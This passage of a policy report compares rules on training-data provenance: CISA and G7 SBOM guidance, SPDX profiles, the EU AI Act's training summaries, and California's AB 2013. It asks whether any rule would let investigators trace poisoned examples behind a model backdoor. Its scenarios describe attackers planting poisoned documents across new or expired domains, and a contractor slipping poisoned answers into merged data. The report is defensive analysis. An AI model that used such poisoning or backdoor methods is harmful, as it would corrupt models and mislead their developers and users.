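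That distinction would be useful for training data. A customer could tell data marked "source unknown," which nobody can trace, from data marked "source withheld," whose source an investigator might still learn. However, CISA and its partners add no fields for AI and let suppliers omit files that aren't code, so a supplier could follow the general guidance without listing any training data. The document also creates no new obligations, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM.

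Companies usually exchange SBOMs in one of two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Version 3.0 of SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets. These have fields for how a developer collected and prepared the data, and they can link a model to its training sets. The basic unit for data is the dataset. SPDX can also describe single files, so a developer who stores one image per file could list every image, but the format doesn't require this.

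### The EU's rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, even if they release their models openly. The European Commission's template for this summary covers public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data.

For web pages, the developer lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it collected from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of ten million domains, a large company would list a million and a small one 1,000.

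A newspaper with a large website could probably find its domain on the list, but not which articles the developer used or when it copied them. The list is even less useful against poisoning. If an attacker put one document on each of 250 new domains, the domains would almost certainly all be too small to appear.

Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which covers the type and provenance of the data and how they selected and cleaned it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation, but the public can't see it. This second duty doesn't apply to most openly released models.

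The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Other rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must have suitable practices for managing training data that cover how they collected it and where it came from. National regulators can get full access to the training data, so they could examine any source labels the developer kept. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

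Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the voluntary G7 elements could help organisations meet some of the AI Act's obligations. A company that fills in the G7 fields would have some of the necessary information, but it would still need a separate count of the content from each web domain for the public summary.

### California's disclosure law

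Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. Developers must also describe any cleaning or processing and give the period in which they collected the data.

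The California law doesn't require a list of web domains, so developers can comply with less detail about a crawl than the EU template requires. It also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement falls under the state's general consumer law.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing, among other things, that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so a duty to disclose individual examples would probably face even stronger opposition.

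### Whether any rule requires tracing single examples

| Rule or guidance | Status | Finest level of detail | Who can see it | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Voluntary | Single items, for hashes and recorded changes | Not specified | Abort training and audit the data |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, updated 2026 | Voluntary | Sources of training data | Customers | Only what a contract provides |
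| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026 | Voluntary | Dataset | Not specified | Nothing |
| CISA and partners, 2026 | Voluntary | Software component | Authorised recipients | Customer may treat the list as incomplete |
| EU public summary | Binding | Dataset, and the largest web domains | Everyone | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding, but postponed | Dataset | Regulators, who can also inspect the data | Fine |
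| California's AB 2013 | Binding | Dataset | Everyone | No penalty in the law itself |

None of the binding rules requires a developer to trace individual examples to whoever supplied them. The 2025 joint guidance comes closest, because it calls for a hash of each raw item and a new entry for each altered one. But a developer who followed all of it might still be unable to identify the account that posted a poisoned comment, or show which training step used the comment.

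Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 answers, 250 of them poisoned, and the developer merges them with answers from 19 other companies. The developer could describe the result in a G7 bill of materials as one dataset from 20 contributors, with one valid hash, and could meet California's rule by naming the datasets' owners. When the backdoor appeared, neither document would show which contractor had supplied the poisoned answers. An extra column with the contractor's name for each answer would be enough to identify the supplier.

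### Arguments against more detailed duties

The most obvious objection to keeping these records is cost, though storage is a small part of it. If the records took up as much space per example as FG-Trac's logs, those for the OLMo model whose training text OLMoTrace indexed would add only about 3.5% to the size of that text, assuming four bytes per token.

Staff time would cost more, because developers would have to change their software so that every filter and merge keeps the labels, and reconstructing the history of older datasets can take months of reading. A new requirement could reduce this burden by covering only data collected after it takes effect. Small companies would still find compliance harder than large ones would, which is presumably why the EU lets them list fewer domains.

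Developers also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor who knew which sources a company used, and in what proportions, could copy years of work on choosing data. This is a good argument against publishing complete records, but a weaker one against keeping them, because an authority or auditor can inspect them in confidence, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems allow. Developers can also publish only a Merkle root of the record.

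Detailed records can also expose the people who supplied the data, and they give thieves another target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the large collections of data around AI systems are already attractive to attackers. A developer can reduce the risk by replacing names with coded identifiers and storing the key separately. An investigator could then see that 250 poisoned answers came from one account, and ask for the person's identity only with good reason.

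A public list of sources might also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains gives this some support. A list of the sites in a developer's last crawl would similarly suggest where to plant text before the next one. But attackers can already download Common Crawl and see which sites it visits, so secrecy gives little protection to developers who use it. Publication also helps defenders, as it did with LAION-5B.

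The hardest objection to answer is that some of the information doesn't exist. A crawler can record a page's address, but not the author's name if the site doesn't show one. A law that required a name for every example would encourage developers to guess, and false entries would be worse than blank ones. A more realistic law would require the address, time of capture and hash for each page, and let developers mark the author as unknown.
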